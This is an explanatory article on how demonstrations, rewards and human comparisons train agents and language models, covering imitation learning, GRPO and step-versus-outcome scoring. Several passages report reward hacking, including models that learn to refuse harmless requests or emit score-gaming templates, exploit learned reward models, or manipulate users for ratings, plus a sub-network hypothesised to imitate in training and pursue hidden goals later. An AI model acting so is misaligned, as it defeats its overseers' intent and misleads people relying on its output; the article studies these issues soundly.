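# Learning from demonstrations, rewards and human preferences: how the form of supervision shapes what an agent learns and exploits

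## Demonstrations, rewards and comparisons: what each tells a learning agent

In machine learning, an agent is a program that takes actions, such as steering a robot, playing a game or writing an answer to a question. Engineers usually train an agent rather than write out what it should do in every situation, so they need some signal of what people want. A person can demonstrate the task while the engineers record it, a person or software standing in for one can score what the agent does, or a person can compare two of the agent's attempts and say which is better. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chat assistants, now commonly use all three on the same model.

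Demonstrations, rewards and comparisons each specify only part of what the person wants. Training determines how the agent behaves where the signal is incomplete, and the agent sometimes copies actions that serve no purpose or learns behaviour that scores well but defeats the purpose of the task.

### The basic vocabulary

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, using a numerical score. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook sets out the basic loop. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, the *state*, and selects an *action*. The environment, which is everything outside the agent, then returns a new state and a number, the *reward*. The agent's *policy* gives the probability of taking each action in each state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states, actions and rewards from one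 run.

Training aims to raise the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward that follows the first action, r₂ the reward that follows the second, and so on. The *discount factor* γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1. When γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and as γ approaches 1, distant rewards count nearly as much as immediate ones. Because both the policy and the environment can be random, researchers judge a policy by its expected return, the average return over all the trajectories it could produce.

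Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" holds that whatever people mean by a goal comes down to maximising the expected cumulative value of a single number, the reward. Even if that is right, somebody has to supply the reward. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that in many real problems, defining a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) argue that engineers cannot rely on hand-written rewards for complex real-world tasks, so people should communicate the objective to the agent directly. Their agents learned Atari games from a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons.

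### A robot three squares from a door

A small task can show how the signals differ. A robot stands in a corridor, three squares from a door it should reach. Its state is the square it occupies. It can step forward, step back or stay put, and the attempt ends when it reaches the door or time runs out.

Suppose a person drives the robot to the door. The log has three entries: three squares away, forward; two squares away, forward; one square away, forward. This is a *demonstration*, a record of someone doing the task that the agent can learn from. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines *imitation learning* as using such records to approximate the expert's policy. The simplest method is *behavioural cloning*, which uses supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action from the situation. No entry in the log refers to the door. If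 the driver had stopped on the middle square to answer a colleague's question, the log would have a fourth entry, "stay put", which would look just like the others.

An end-of-task reward provides almost the opposite information. The robot gets one point when it arrives and zero for every other move, whatever route it takes. If it paces the corridor before arriving, it earns the same point, reduced only by any discount for lateness. If it never arrives, it gets only zeros, and it cannot tell from those alone whether it came close.

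With a step-by-step reward, the robot might earn some credit for each move that brings it one square closer to the door. It then earns credit for its first forward step, even if it never reaches the door. Whether it could keep collecting credit without arriving depends on how much it loses for each backward step, which the designer needs to consider but may overlook.

For a comparison, a person watches two replays, one in which the robot goes straight to the door in three moves and another in which it steps back first and arrives in five. The person picks the direct one without giving a reason. They may have preferred it because it was faster, or because the slower robot scraped the wall. This kind of judgment is called *preference feedback*. Developers usually gather many such judgments and use them to train a *reward model*, which predicts how good an attempt is. The agent then trains on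 the reward model's scores. People find comparisons easier to give than ratings, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), but each comparison carries little information, and a reward model trained on them can credit the wrong feature of an attempt.

### Completeness, procedurality and density

Metz and colleagues surveyed 141 papers and classified human feedback much more finely, along nine dimensions. These include the person's intent (to evaluate, instruct or describe) and how much behaviour the feedback refers to, from a single action to the agent's behaviour as a whole. Three properties matter most for what an agent will copy and what it will exploit.

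*Completeness* is how fully the signal covers what the supervisor cares about. *Procedurality* is how far the signal prescribes how to do the task as well as what result to reach. *Density* is how often the agent receives a signal within one attempt. A *sparse reward* comes rarely, usually once at the end for success or failure, while a *dense reward* gives credit for intermediate steps or partial success.

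| Signal | Completeness | Procedurality | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Broad in the situations shown, nil elsewhere; purpose missing | High: an action for every state visited | High: every step |
| End-of-task reward | Only what the success test checks | Very low | Low: once per attempt |
| Step-by-step reward | Only what the designer chose to score | Varies with what earns the credit | High: up to every step |
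| Comparison of two attempts | Anything the judge notices, with no breakdown | Low, unless the judge favours a particular manner | Low: one judgment per pair |

How often a signal arrives, how much information it contains and how closely it prescribes behavior are separate properties. A demonstration supplies an action at every step and specifies the method exactly, but it leaves out the purpose. A robot that has learned only "forward, forward, forward" therefore can't tell how to adjust if someone moves the door. A reward given at the end of the task specifies the purpose and leaves the agent to find a method.

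A reward's density is also independent of whether it prescribes a procedure. Sutton and Barto describe a robot in a maze that loses one point for every time step before it escapes. This reward is dense because it arrives at every step, but it penalizes only delay and prescribes no route. A supervisor could instead make the reward sparse but procedural by waiting until the robot reaches the door, then awarding a single point for having kept to a painted line on the floor.

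The completeness of a reward can also vary independently of its density. In another of Sutton and Barto's examples, a robot arm earns a point for each object it puts in place and loses a little at every step for jerky motion. The penalty makes the signal denser, and it also covers smoothness, which the designer cares about but the placement reward missed. Sutton and Barto also warn that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game. That extra reward is just as dense, but it adds nothing that the player wanted for its own sake.

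A person gives one judgment about two whole attempts, or two stretches of them, but the reward model trained on those judgments can score each separate action, which the table doesn't show. The agent may therefore receive a dense reward derived from sparse feedback, in which the reward model estimates how much credit each action deserves. Coarse feedback always has to be divided among actions in some way. Kaufmann and colleagues note that finer feedback is much easier for an agent to learn from but often too tedious for people to give.

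### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

A *true reward* measures what the supervisor wants, but it is usually unavailable during training. The agent is trained instead on a substitute, or *proxy reward*, such as the point at the door, the credit for each step or the reward model's score. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of *reward hacking*, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. In a well-known example, the boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups and ignored the track.

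Their definition compares policies in pairs. Write J_proxy(π) for the expected return of policy π on the proxy reward, and J_true(π) for its expected return on the true one. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Switching from π to π′ would increase the proxy reward but reduce the true reward. The definition requires only that such a pair exists, even if training never finds it. Skalse and colleagues chose this strict standard because nobody can predict well which sequence of policies a training run will follow.

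In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is incomplete but unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while having a lower true value. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the owner values the first outcome at 1 and the second at 2.

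Ignoring differences between the rooms' values can cause the same problem as leaving a room out. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, with the kitchen worth the most, a proxy that assigns 1 to each is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy fails because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (truly worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

So an incomplete proxy is dangerous only if the things it omits can together outweigh something it counts. With three rooms, one can check this by hand. But Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that mix actions at random, an informative proxy avoids this danger only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does.

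Experimenters often use the term "reward hacking" a little more loosely, to mean raising the proxy reward without improving the true reward, and this sense is more useful for reading their results. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a recent case in models that work with more than text. Under imperfect rewards, some models learned to refuse harmless or ambiguous requests because the scoring was lopsided, and others settled on a template that scored well whatever the input. The gains in proxy reward were concentrated in samples that a more trustworthy check rejected.

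A faulty proxy reward can also do harm without reward hacking. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that training can stall around a bad output if its proxy reward is higher than the policy's current average but lower than the best output's.

### How developers train language models

The same vocabulary fits a language model. Its state is the text so far, its action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and its trajectory is a finished answer. Developers start with a model that has already learned to predict ordinary text and first apply *supervised fine-tuning*. They collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model to make those responses as probable as possible, token by token. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this as mimicking expert demonstrations, and it amounts to behavioural cloning with tokens as actions. The second stage, reinforcement learning,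 needs only prompts because the model writes its own responses. In the version that *Select and Improve* (2026) compares with supervised fine-tuning, a reward function marks each response 1 or 0, and training raises the expected mark. The marks may also come from a reward model trained on human comparisons, which usually gives graded scores instead. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes the stages as teaching form through examples, taste through a learned judge, and judgment through a program such as a unit test.

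A widely used algorithm for the reinforcement stage is *group-relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model writes a group of answers, 64 of them in the original experiments, and a reward model or a checking program scores each one. The algorithm then converts each score rᵢ into an *advantage*, a measure of how the answer did against its own group:

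advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If one answer in a group of four is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the right answer's tokens more probable and the wrong answers' tokens less probable. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain by shifting a token's probability, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the task from that group. Verma calls this failure "advantage collapse".

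The earlier standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), requires a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate expected returns. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, gives the lower memory and computation requirements as a reason for preferring GRPO.

GRPO in its basic form still works from a sparse reward. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, so a mistake that the model later corrected gets the same credit as the rest of a correct answer. Scoring only the final result of an attempt is called *outcome supervision*. *DeepSeekMath* also tested *process supervision*, in which a separate model scores each step of the reasoning and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised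 scores from that point on.

### The positions in dispute

Advocates of imitation argue that demonstrations of competent behaviour convey much that people fail to write into a score. Sutton and Barto argue for rewarding the agent only for the result people want, since an agent rewarded for subgoals may learn to achieve them without reaching the goal. Supporters of step rewards respond that people should score each step, because a single score at the end of a long attempt gives the agent too little to learn from. Supporters of preference feedback argue that people can often recognise the better of two attempts even when they can neither perform the task well nor write down a reward for it.

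## The case for learning by imitation

An agent that learns by imitating competent people needs no reward function. Supporters of imitation argue that such an agent has no score to raise in unintended ways, and that its behaviour should stay within the range people have shown.

Imitation is appealing partly because it is convenient. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) points out that in many tasks, such as grasping an object with a robot hand, people can easily show the behaviour but struggle to design a reward that produces it. Imitation also avoids the long trial-and-error search of reinforcement learning. A textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, *Learning from imitation*, says that safety researchers favour imitation because programmers who write rewards overlook odd ways of earning them.

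Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a very advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. A system that did both would be a terrible imitation of a person, and training pushes towards good imitations. They contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible.

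*Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, an online post, takes a similar view but adds the condition that the model must keep acting as the person would in new circumstances and over long runs. Most technical work on imitation concerns that condition.

Imitation also limits how well an agent can perform. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that its methods do not in general aim to outperform the expert. If a cloned policy used a helpful pattern that the demonstrator missed, it would copy the demonstrator less accurately.

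### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning fits a policy π to the demonstrator's recorded choices by minimising

loss(π) = average of −log π(a | s) over the recorded pairs (s, a)

where s is a state, a is the action the demonstrator took there, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to that action. With natural logarithms, a policy that gives the demonstrated action a probability of 0.9 pays a penalty of 0.11. At 0.5 the penalty is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6.

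The loss does not depend on the consequences of an action. A driving policy that gives the right action a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 whether the car is on an empty plain or at the edge of a cliff. The loss also covers only states in the record. The corridor robot's record starts three squares from the door, so training puts no direct constraint on what the robot does if it steps back to a fourth square.

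### How small mistakes compound

That fourth square is a small case of a general problem, which Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed. Suppose a cloned policy errs with probability ε per step in the states the demonstrator visits, and a run lasts T steps. Over the run it has roughly εT chances of a first mistake. Each mistake may take it somewhere no demonstration covers, and there it may go wrong at every remaining step, of which there are up to T. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost of a run, then

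J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + εT².

With ε = 1% and T = 20, the extra cost can reach 0.01 × 20² = 4. Twenty independent predictions with the same error rate would contain 0.2 mistakes on average.

The figure of 4 is an upper bound, up to constants. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote an exact formula for one bad case, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before:

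expected mistakes = T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)]/(4ε) + 1/2

The formula fits a sequence in which one slip makes every later item wrong until a second slip cancels it. For the same ε and T, it gives about 1.9, which is less than half the bound but still more than nine times 0.2.

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The expert first demonstrates the task, and a policy learns from the demonstrations. The policy then runs on its own, and the expert labels each state it reached with the action the expert would have taken. These labels are added to the dataset, a new policy trains on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. The training data thus come to include the states that the learner's own mistakes produce.

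If a policy errs with probability ε in the states that it visits itself, its cost satisfies

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uεT,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, the example gives 0.2 instead of 4. The two values of ε are not quite the same quantity, though, since one is an error rate on the expert's states and the other an error rate on the learner's. It may be harder to get the second one down to 1%.

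The gain also depends on u, which is small when a driver can correct a mistake within a few steps, such as drifting towards the edge of a lane. A driver who goes over a cliff can't recover, so u grows with T and the bound is no better than the one for cloning. In tests on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger outperformed earlier methods. But it requires an expert to stay available to label situations the expert would never have got into.

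For over a decade these bounds were the standard argument against plain cloning. Foster and colleagues showed that the argument is weaker than it looks. The log losses along a demonstration add up to the negative log probability of the whole trajectory, so a policy that gives even one demonstrated action almost no probability scores very badly, however well it does on the other steps. If the policy uses the same parameters at every step, the candidate policies include the expert, and the expert is deterministic, then the gap in total reward between clone and expert grows in proportion to T rather than T², when each step gives at most one unit of reward. Without further assumptions about the candidate policies, access to the expert during training cannot improve on this.

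Foster and colleagues also trained clones on a simulated walking robot and on an Atari game for runs of different lengths. After they rescaled reward to remove the effect of length, the clones' shortfall did not grow on longer runs. They conclude that the old theory does not explain why cloning can be unstable in practice.

### When the expert makes mistakes

One explanation is that real experts are noisy. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert who usually follows a good policy but, with probability η at each step, takes an action from some other distribution. The learner sees only this noisy behaviour and has to perform as well as the good policy.

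In the worst case, cloning then needs a number of demonstrations that grows with (1 − η)^−(T+2). With 20% noise, that factor is about 135 for 20 steps and over seven billion for 100 steps. The growth is exponential because long runs without corrupted actions are rare. At that noise level, an expert gets through 20 steps without one only about 1% of the time, so the recordings contain few examples of how a good run ends. No other method that learns from a fixed set of recordings can avoid this exponential growth.

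Querying the expert on the learner's own states avoids this, because the number of rounds needed then grows at most with a power of T. For language models, this approach is called *on-policy distillation*. A student model writes an answer, a teacher model gives its probabilities for each next token of that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This applies DAgger's idea to text, with more informative labels. For example, a clone would learn only that the driver turned right, whereas a distilled student might learn that the teacher gave turning right a probability of 80%.

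The theorems assume that the learner can represent the clean expert's policy. They also assume either that the learner knows the noise level and distribution, or that the clean expert is deterministic and the noise is limited and spread thinly over many actions.

The experiments don't show that distillation beats cloning in general. In one, small models were trained to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate sums. With a noise-free teacher, most methods worked, and cloning was the fastest. With 20% noise, models trained by cloning or standard on-policy distillation learned nothing, even after more than a million queries to the teacher. Only the variants designed by Sriraman and colleagues worked, reaching perfect accuracy. The main difference is that their student always writes its most probable token when it generates practice answers, while the standard student samples at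 random.

The other experiment used school mathematics problems and a student much smaller than the teacher. Every on-policy method beat cloning, even with the ordinary teacher. When the researchers made the teacher so random that its accuracy fell to zero, only one of their two variants learned anything.

### Inferring the goal instead of copying the actions

DAgger and distillation still copy the expert's choices. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead uses the demonstrations as evidence of what the expert was trying to achieve. It estimates a reward function that would explain them, then trains or plans with that reward. If the estimated reward captures the expert's goal, the agent can adapt when conditions change and may even outperform the expert.

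The difficulty is that many goals fit the same behaviour. In the corridor, "forward, forward, forward" is the best behaviour whether the robot earns a point at the door, earns a point for every forward step, or loses points for standing near its starting corner. These rewards produce the same behaviour until somebody moves the door behind the robot. Then the first reward would make it turn round, and the second would keep it going forward. CeSIA gives the extreme case of a reward that is zero everywhere, which fits any demonstration because every policy is optimal for it.

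A few demonstrations with the door in different places would rule out the reward for forward steps, but more demonstrations would never rule out the zero reward. An algorithm therefore needs another principle for choosing among the rewards that remain.

Inverse reinforcement learning algorithms also commonly assume that the demonstrator acts optimally. If the driver stopped the robot to answer a colleague's question, an algorithm with that assumption must infer that stopping was valuable. Accounting for human mistakes requires a model of human error, which CeSIA considers as hard to build as a full model of human behaviour. Researchers cannot identify the right model by how accurately it predicts people, because a perfectly accurate predictor would reproduce their mistakes too.

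Imitation appeals to some people because it leaves no score to game, but it can lose that advantage when an agent infers a reward from demonstrations. Once the agent starts to optimise the inferred reward, that reward is a proxy and can be hackable like any other.

### Copying the procedure as well as the actions

Another way to get more out of an expert is to record how the expert decided. Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, noted that the "experts" in many datasets are really search or planning programs. Researchers ran these programs, kept the chosen actions and threw the working away. *Procedure cloning* keeps the working. If x₀, x₁, …, x_L are the intermediate results that lead from state s to action a, the loss for one example is

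−log p(x₀ | s) − Σ log p(xₗ | earlier x's, s) − log p(a | all x's, s)

with the sum running over l from 1 to L. Dropping the terms that predict the intermediate results, and letting the action depend on the state alone, gives back behavioural cloning.

The clearest test of procedure cloning used mazes. The expert was a breadth-first search, which spreads outwards one ring of squares at a time until it meets the goal, then traces the path back. Procedure cloning trained a network to predict a snapshot of the search after each expansion. In a new maze, the network generated its own sequence of snapshots and used the last one to determine the next move. It reached the goal in 100% of mazes with layouts absent from training. The behavioural clone never reached the goal in the larger unseen mazes, although it solved nearly all of its training mazes.

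A third network learned to predict the search record as a side task but did not use its prediction to choose the move. This helped in the smaller mazes but not in the larger ones, so the benefit came from computing the move through the search procedure, not merely from having more data to predict.

Both clones received highly procedural supervision, but one copied a route that works in only one maze, while the other copied a search method that works in all of them. More procedural detail should help generalisation when the procedure determines the action and stays valid as the situation changes, and when the learner can carry it out with the information it has.

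Results in other tasks were less dramatic. In one, two simulated robot arms learned to sweep particles into bowls by imitating a script that used exact object positions. The learner saw only camera images, so it first predicted the script's target point and then the movement. It scored 83.9% on the success measure, compared with 78.2% for the previous best method.

This approach has drawbacks because the network has to generate all the intermediate results before it acts, and someone has to decide how to write down the expert's steps. If the expert's procedure includes pointless steps, the network may learn those too.

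*Thought Cloning* (2023) applied the same idea to people who think aloud while they act. The agent learns to produce the thought and then the action. It was trained on synthetic thoughts instead of human ones and tested in a simulated world where it followed simple instructions. There it outperformed behavioural cloning and generalised better to unfamiliar tasks. Because its thoughts appeared before its actions, the experimenters could stop almost all unsafe behaviour before it happened.

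Supervised training on reasoning traces does much the same for language models. The loss is that of procedure cloning, with the question as s, the written reasoning as the x's and the final answer as a. One important difference is that the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer, whereas a breadth-first search does produce the move that follows it. Another is that a long trace is a long sequence of actions, so if the teacher sometimes makes mistakes, the results on noisy experts apply with a large T.

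### An imitator that asks for help

All the guarantees so far assume that the task resets. A driving program can learn from crashing only if it gets a new car after each crash. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitator for a world that never resets in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), and their work is the formal core of the safety case for imitation.

The imitator starts with a large collection of possible models of the demonstrator and updates their weights as it watches. At each step it considers only the most credible models, and it takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them gives. Because the models' predictions differ, these probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator lets the demonstrator choose the action.

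Suppose two credible models of the demonstrator remain. In the first, the demonstrator goes left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4. In the second, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The imitator goes left with probability 0.6, goes right with probability 0.2, and with probability 0.2 asks the demonstrator to act. If the second model is true, the demonstrator goes right in a fifth of the cases where the imitator asks, so the total probability of going right is 0.24, compared with 0.2 if the demonstrator had acted alone.

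As long as the true model is among the credible ones, the imitator's probability of taking any given action is at most the demonstrator's multiplied by 1 plus the probability of asking for help, so the imitator never takes an action the demonstrator would never take. Cohen and colleagues prove that requests for help become rarer over time, and that events that are sufficiently unlikely when the demonstrator acts stay unlikely when the imitator acts.

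A simulated travel agent, whose clients leave if its restaurant recommendations stop matching their tastes, illustrates the method. The imitator began with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 32,768 time steps it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. Three-eighths of the steps required a recommendation, so the imitator asked for help with roughly 4% of its recommendations.

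The theorems guarantee much less than that. One limits the sum, over all time, of the cubed probabilities of asking. With the settings of the travel example and equal starting weights, that limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to rule anything out in a run of that length. The limit on bad events is similarly loose. As the demonstrator's own probability of causing them falls, the limit falls only with a power of the logarithm of that probability.

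The assumptions are also demanding. The true demonstrator has to be among the imitator's models, which Cohen and colleagues concede is infeasible in many real settings. Designers have to set the threshold for a "credible" model without knowing how much weight the true model started with. The limit on bad events also requires the environment to respond to an action the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. The demonstrator has to be safe too, because the theorems only preserve the demonstrator's own safety record.

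Critics of the broader safety claim doubt that training would produce a faithful imitator. David Krueger suggested that a learner might settle on "achieve this goal optimally" because it may be a simpler pattern than "achieve it as a human would". Cohen and Hutter reply that the two patterns are easy to tell apart, because no human has ever taken over the world to make sure of achieving a goal.

A harder objection is adapted from an argument by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. A sub-program with its own goals might arise inside the network, imitate well during training so that it survives, and act on its goals later. Cohen and Hutter answer that during training such a sub-program only approves the output of the part that really imitates. A constant "yes" would do the same, so training should gradually remove the sub-program. They admit that this argument is not conclusive and that it depends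 on the network's architecture. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post introducing the cautious imitator, offers a different protection. If a corrupted model starts to deviate while an honest one is still credible, their predictions differ, and the imitator asks for help.

None of this automatically applies to a language model that starts as an imitator and then trains on rewards. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that the usual penalty for departing from the imitator's behaviour is not a reliable safeguard. In unfamiliar situations a good predictor is uncertain about what people would do, so it gives some probability to actions that no trusted person would take, and an agent pursuing reward can exploit this. They propose instead the rule "Don't do anything I mightn't do", which builds on the imitator that asks for help.

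## Rewarding the result or rewarding each step: the case for each

Anyone who trains an agent on a reward has to decide which parts of an attempt should earn it. People who favour outcome supervision, which scores only the result, worry about mistakes in judging the steps, while those who favour process supervision, which scores each step, worry about what an agent will learn to do along the way if its steps aren't scored.

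### The case for scoring only the result

A reliable check on the result measures the goal directly. The corridor robot can't earn its point at the door by pacing, and a program can't pass a thorough set of tests just because its code looks tidy. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) suggest, as a rule of thumb, scoring outcomes when a reliable and complete measure of success exists and scoring the process otherwise. They give the example of computer chip design, where engineers can measure the power consumption and area of a finished layout but would need detailed knowledge of chip layout to score each design decision.

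An outcome reward also leaves the agent free to find a method that its trainers would not have taught it. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of its R1 model, without supervised fine-tuning because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored. The reward gave equal weight to reaching a correct result and to putting the reasoning between the required markers. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Although DeepSeek did not reward it for checking its work, the model began to write longer solutions, go back over earlier steps and try other approaches.

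With this freedom, R1-Zero produced reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. Its developers cared about readability, but the reward did not measure it. For R1, they added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which slightly lowered the model's performance.

Another argument for rewarding outcomes is that it gives the agent few targets to exploit. A step reward usually comes from a *process reward model*, a model trained to predict whether each step is good, and the agent can exploit that model's mistakes. DeepSeek used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks, either for results or for steps, because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale training and because retraining them takes computing power and complicates the procedure.

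DeepSeek experimented with process reward models and lists three problems with them. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether a step is correct, since models may label steps poorly and people can't label enough of them. Finally, DeepSeek says that using a learned model to judge steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking". The company still found such models good at picking the best of several finished answers, and it says that its failures do not prove the approach unworkable.

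*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates reward models that score only outcomes as the most resistant to reward hacking. But scoring steps may be more vulnerable only when the judge is a learned model. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the judge with a program that checks each step against a declared specification of its inputs and outputs. This needs no labelled steps and leaves no predictions to exploit, although a step can meet its specification and still be a bad idea.

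### The case for scoring each step

An agent that gets a reward only at the end may never earn one. Under GRPO, a group of answers that all get the same mark teaches the model nothing about the task. If a model solves a problem with probability p and writes G independent answers, the chance of such a group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

With p = 1% and G = 16, the group size for R1-Zero, this comes to 85%, so the model learns least often from the problems that are hardest for it.

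In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) measured how common this is. A model with 1.5 billion parameters earned no reward on 45.6% of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions, and on 82.9% in a harder collection. After one pass of training, the figures were still 39.9% and 78.2%. A model almost five times as large did only slightly better.

Even when some attempts succeed, a reward for the final result does not show which steps were responsible. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) point out in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that most attempts at a hard problem contain an error, so marking another one wrong adds little information. A label on each step shows how much of the solution was correct and where the first error occurred.

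A right answer can also come from bad reasoning. Uesato and colleagues asked a model they had trained how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly found that he uses six a day, then wrote that there are "2 days in a day", doubled the six and gave the right answer, 12. Grading only the final answer gives this solution full marks, and training on that grade makes such reasoning more likely. The score would also overstate how well the model serves a student who wants an explanation.

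### What step labels achieved in mathematics

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of reward on a language task, using school word problems and a model with 70 billion parameters. They counted wrong final answers and *trace errors*, which are right answers that human raters judged to rest on at least one wrong step.

Uesato and colleagues had one version of the model generate 96 solutions to each problem, trained it on those that matched the answer key, and repeated the cycle. They trained another version on worked solutions written by people, which was the most process-based method in the comparison and also a form of imitation learning. They then trained two reward models, one to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer and one to predict whether its steps so far were correct. They used these to choose among finished solutions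 and, in some runs, to supply the reward in training.

| Model trained on | Final answer chosen by | Wrong final answers | Trace errors among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answer key | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
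| Human solutions, then outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then step reward model's scores | Step reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

When the model's most common answer was taken as final, training on the answer key produced almost as many correct final answers as training on human solutions, and it used one to four tokens of supervision per problem instead of hundreds. But it led to much worse reasoning, with a trace error rate of 19.8%, compared with 11.4% for human solutions. These rates are noisy because the raters often disagreed, but the answer key's rate is higher whether a mistake counts only when both raters saw it (7.9% against 4.8%) or when at least one did (31.7% against 18.0%).

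Surprisingly, the outcome reward model's predictions agreed with human labels of the steps 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. This would explain why training on that model's scores produced far better reasoning than training on the answer key itself, and why human step labels brought no visible improvement in the last row. The step reward model also had little training data, because people had labelled only 1,560 solutions.

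Uesato and colleagues warn against extending this result beyond mathematics. Bad reasoning seldom leads to a right answer in mathematics, but in other tasks a bad step can increase the reward. For instance, an assistant that manipulates its user may get a better satisfaction rating.

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, returned to the question with harder problems and many more labels. People marked about 800,000 steps, in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 MATH problems, as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers trained the reward model on each solution only up to its first mistake. This made the comparison fairly straightforward, because both kinds of supervision indicate that every step of a correct solution is right, and the step labels add only the location of the first error in an incorrect one.

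The step reward model, built on GPT-4, scored a solution by multiplying together the probabilities that each step was correct. One doubtful step therefore gives the whole solution a low score. For example, nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.2 give 0.18. Another model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the step reward model picked one solution per problem. Its picks were correct on 78.2% of the problems, clearly more than those of an outcome reward model. On recent exams in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics, which the models could not have seen in training, the step reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model scored 63.8%, and taking the most common answer scored 61.3%.

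These two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the large experiment could not isolate the effect of the labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, labelled by the large step model instead of by people. The models trained on step labels did better at every quantity of data. They also found that the two methods perform about equally well with few step labels and many outcome labels, which may explain the earlier result at DeepMind.

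"Let's Verify Step by Step" never trained a model against the step scores, however. Its 78.2% result measures how well a step judge chooses among solutions from a model that had not learned to exploit that judge. DeepSeek's experience is consistent with this, since its process reward models also ranked finished answers well and caused problems only when used as a reward in training.

### Cheaper labels and mixed rewards

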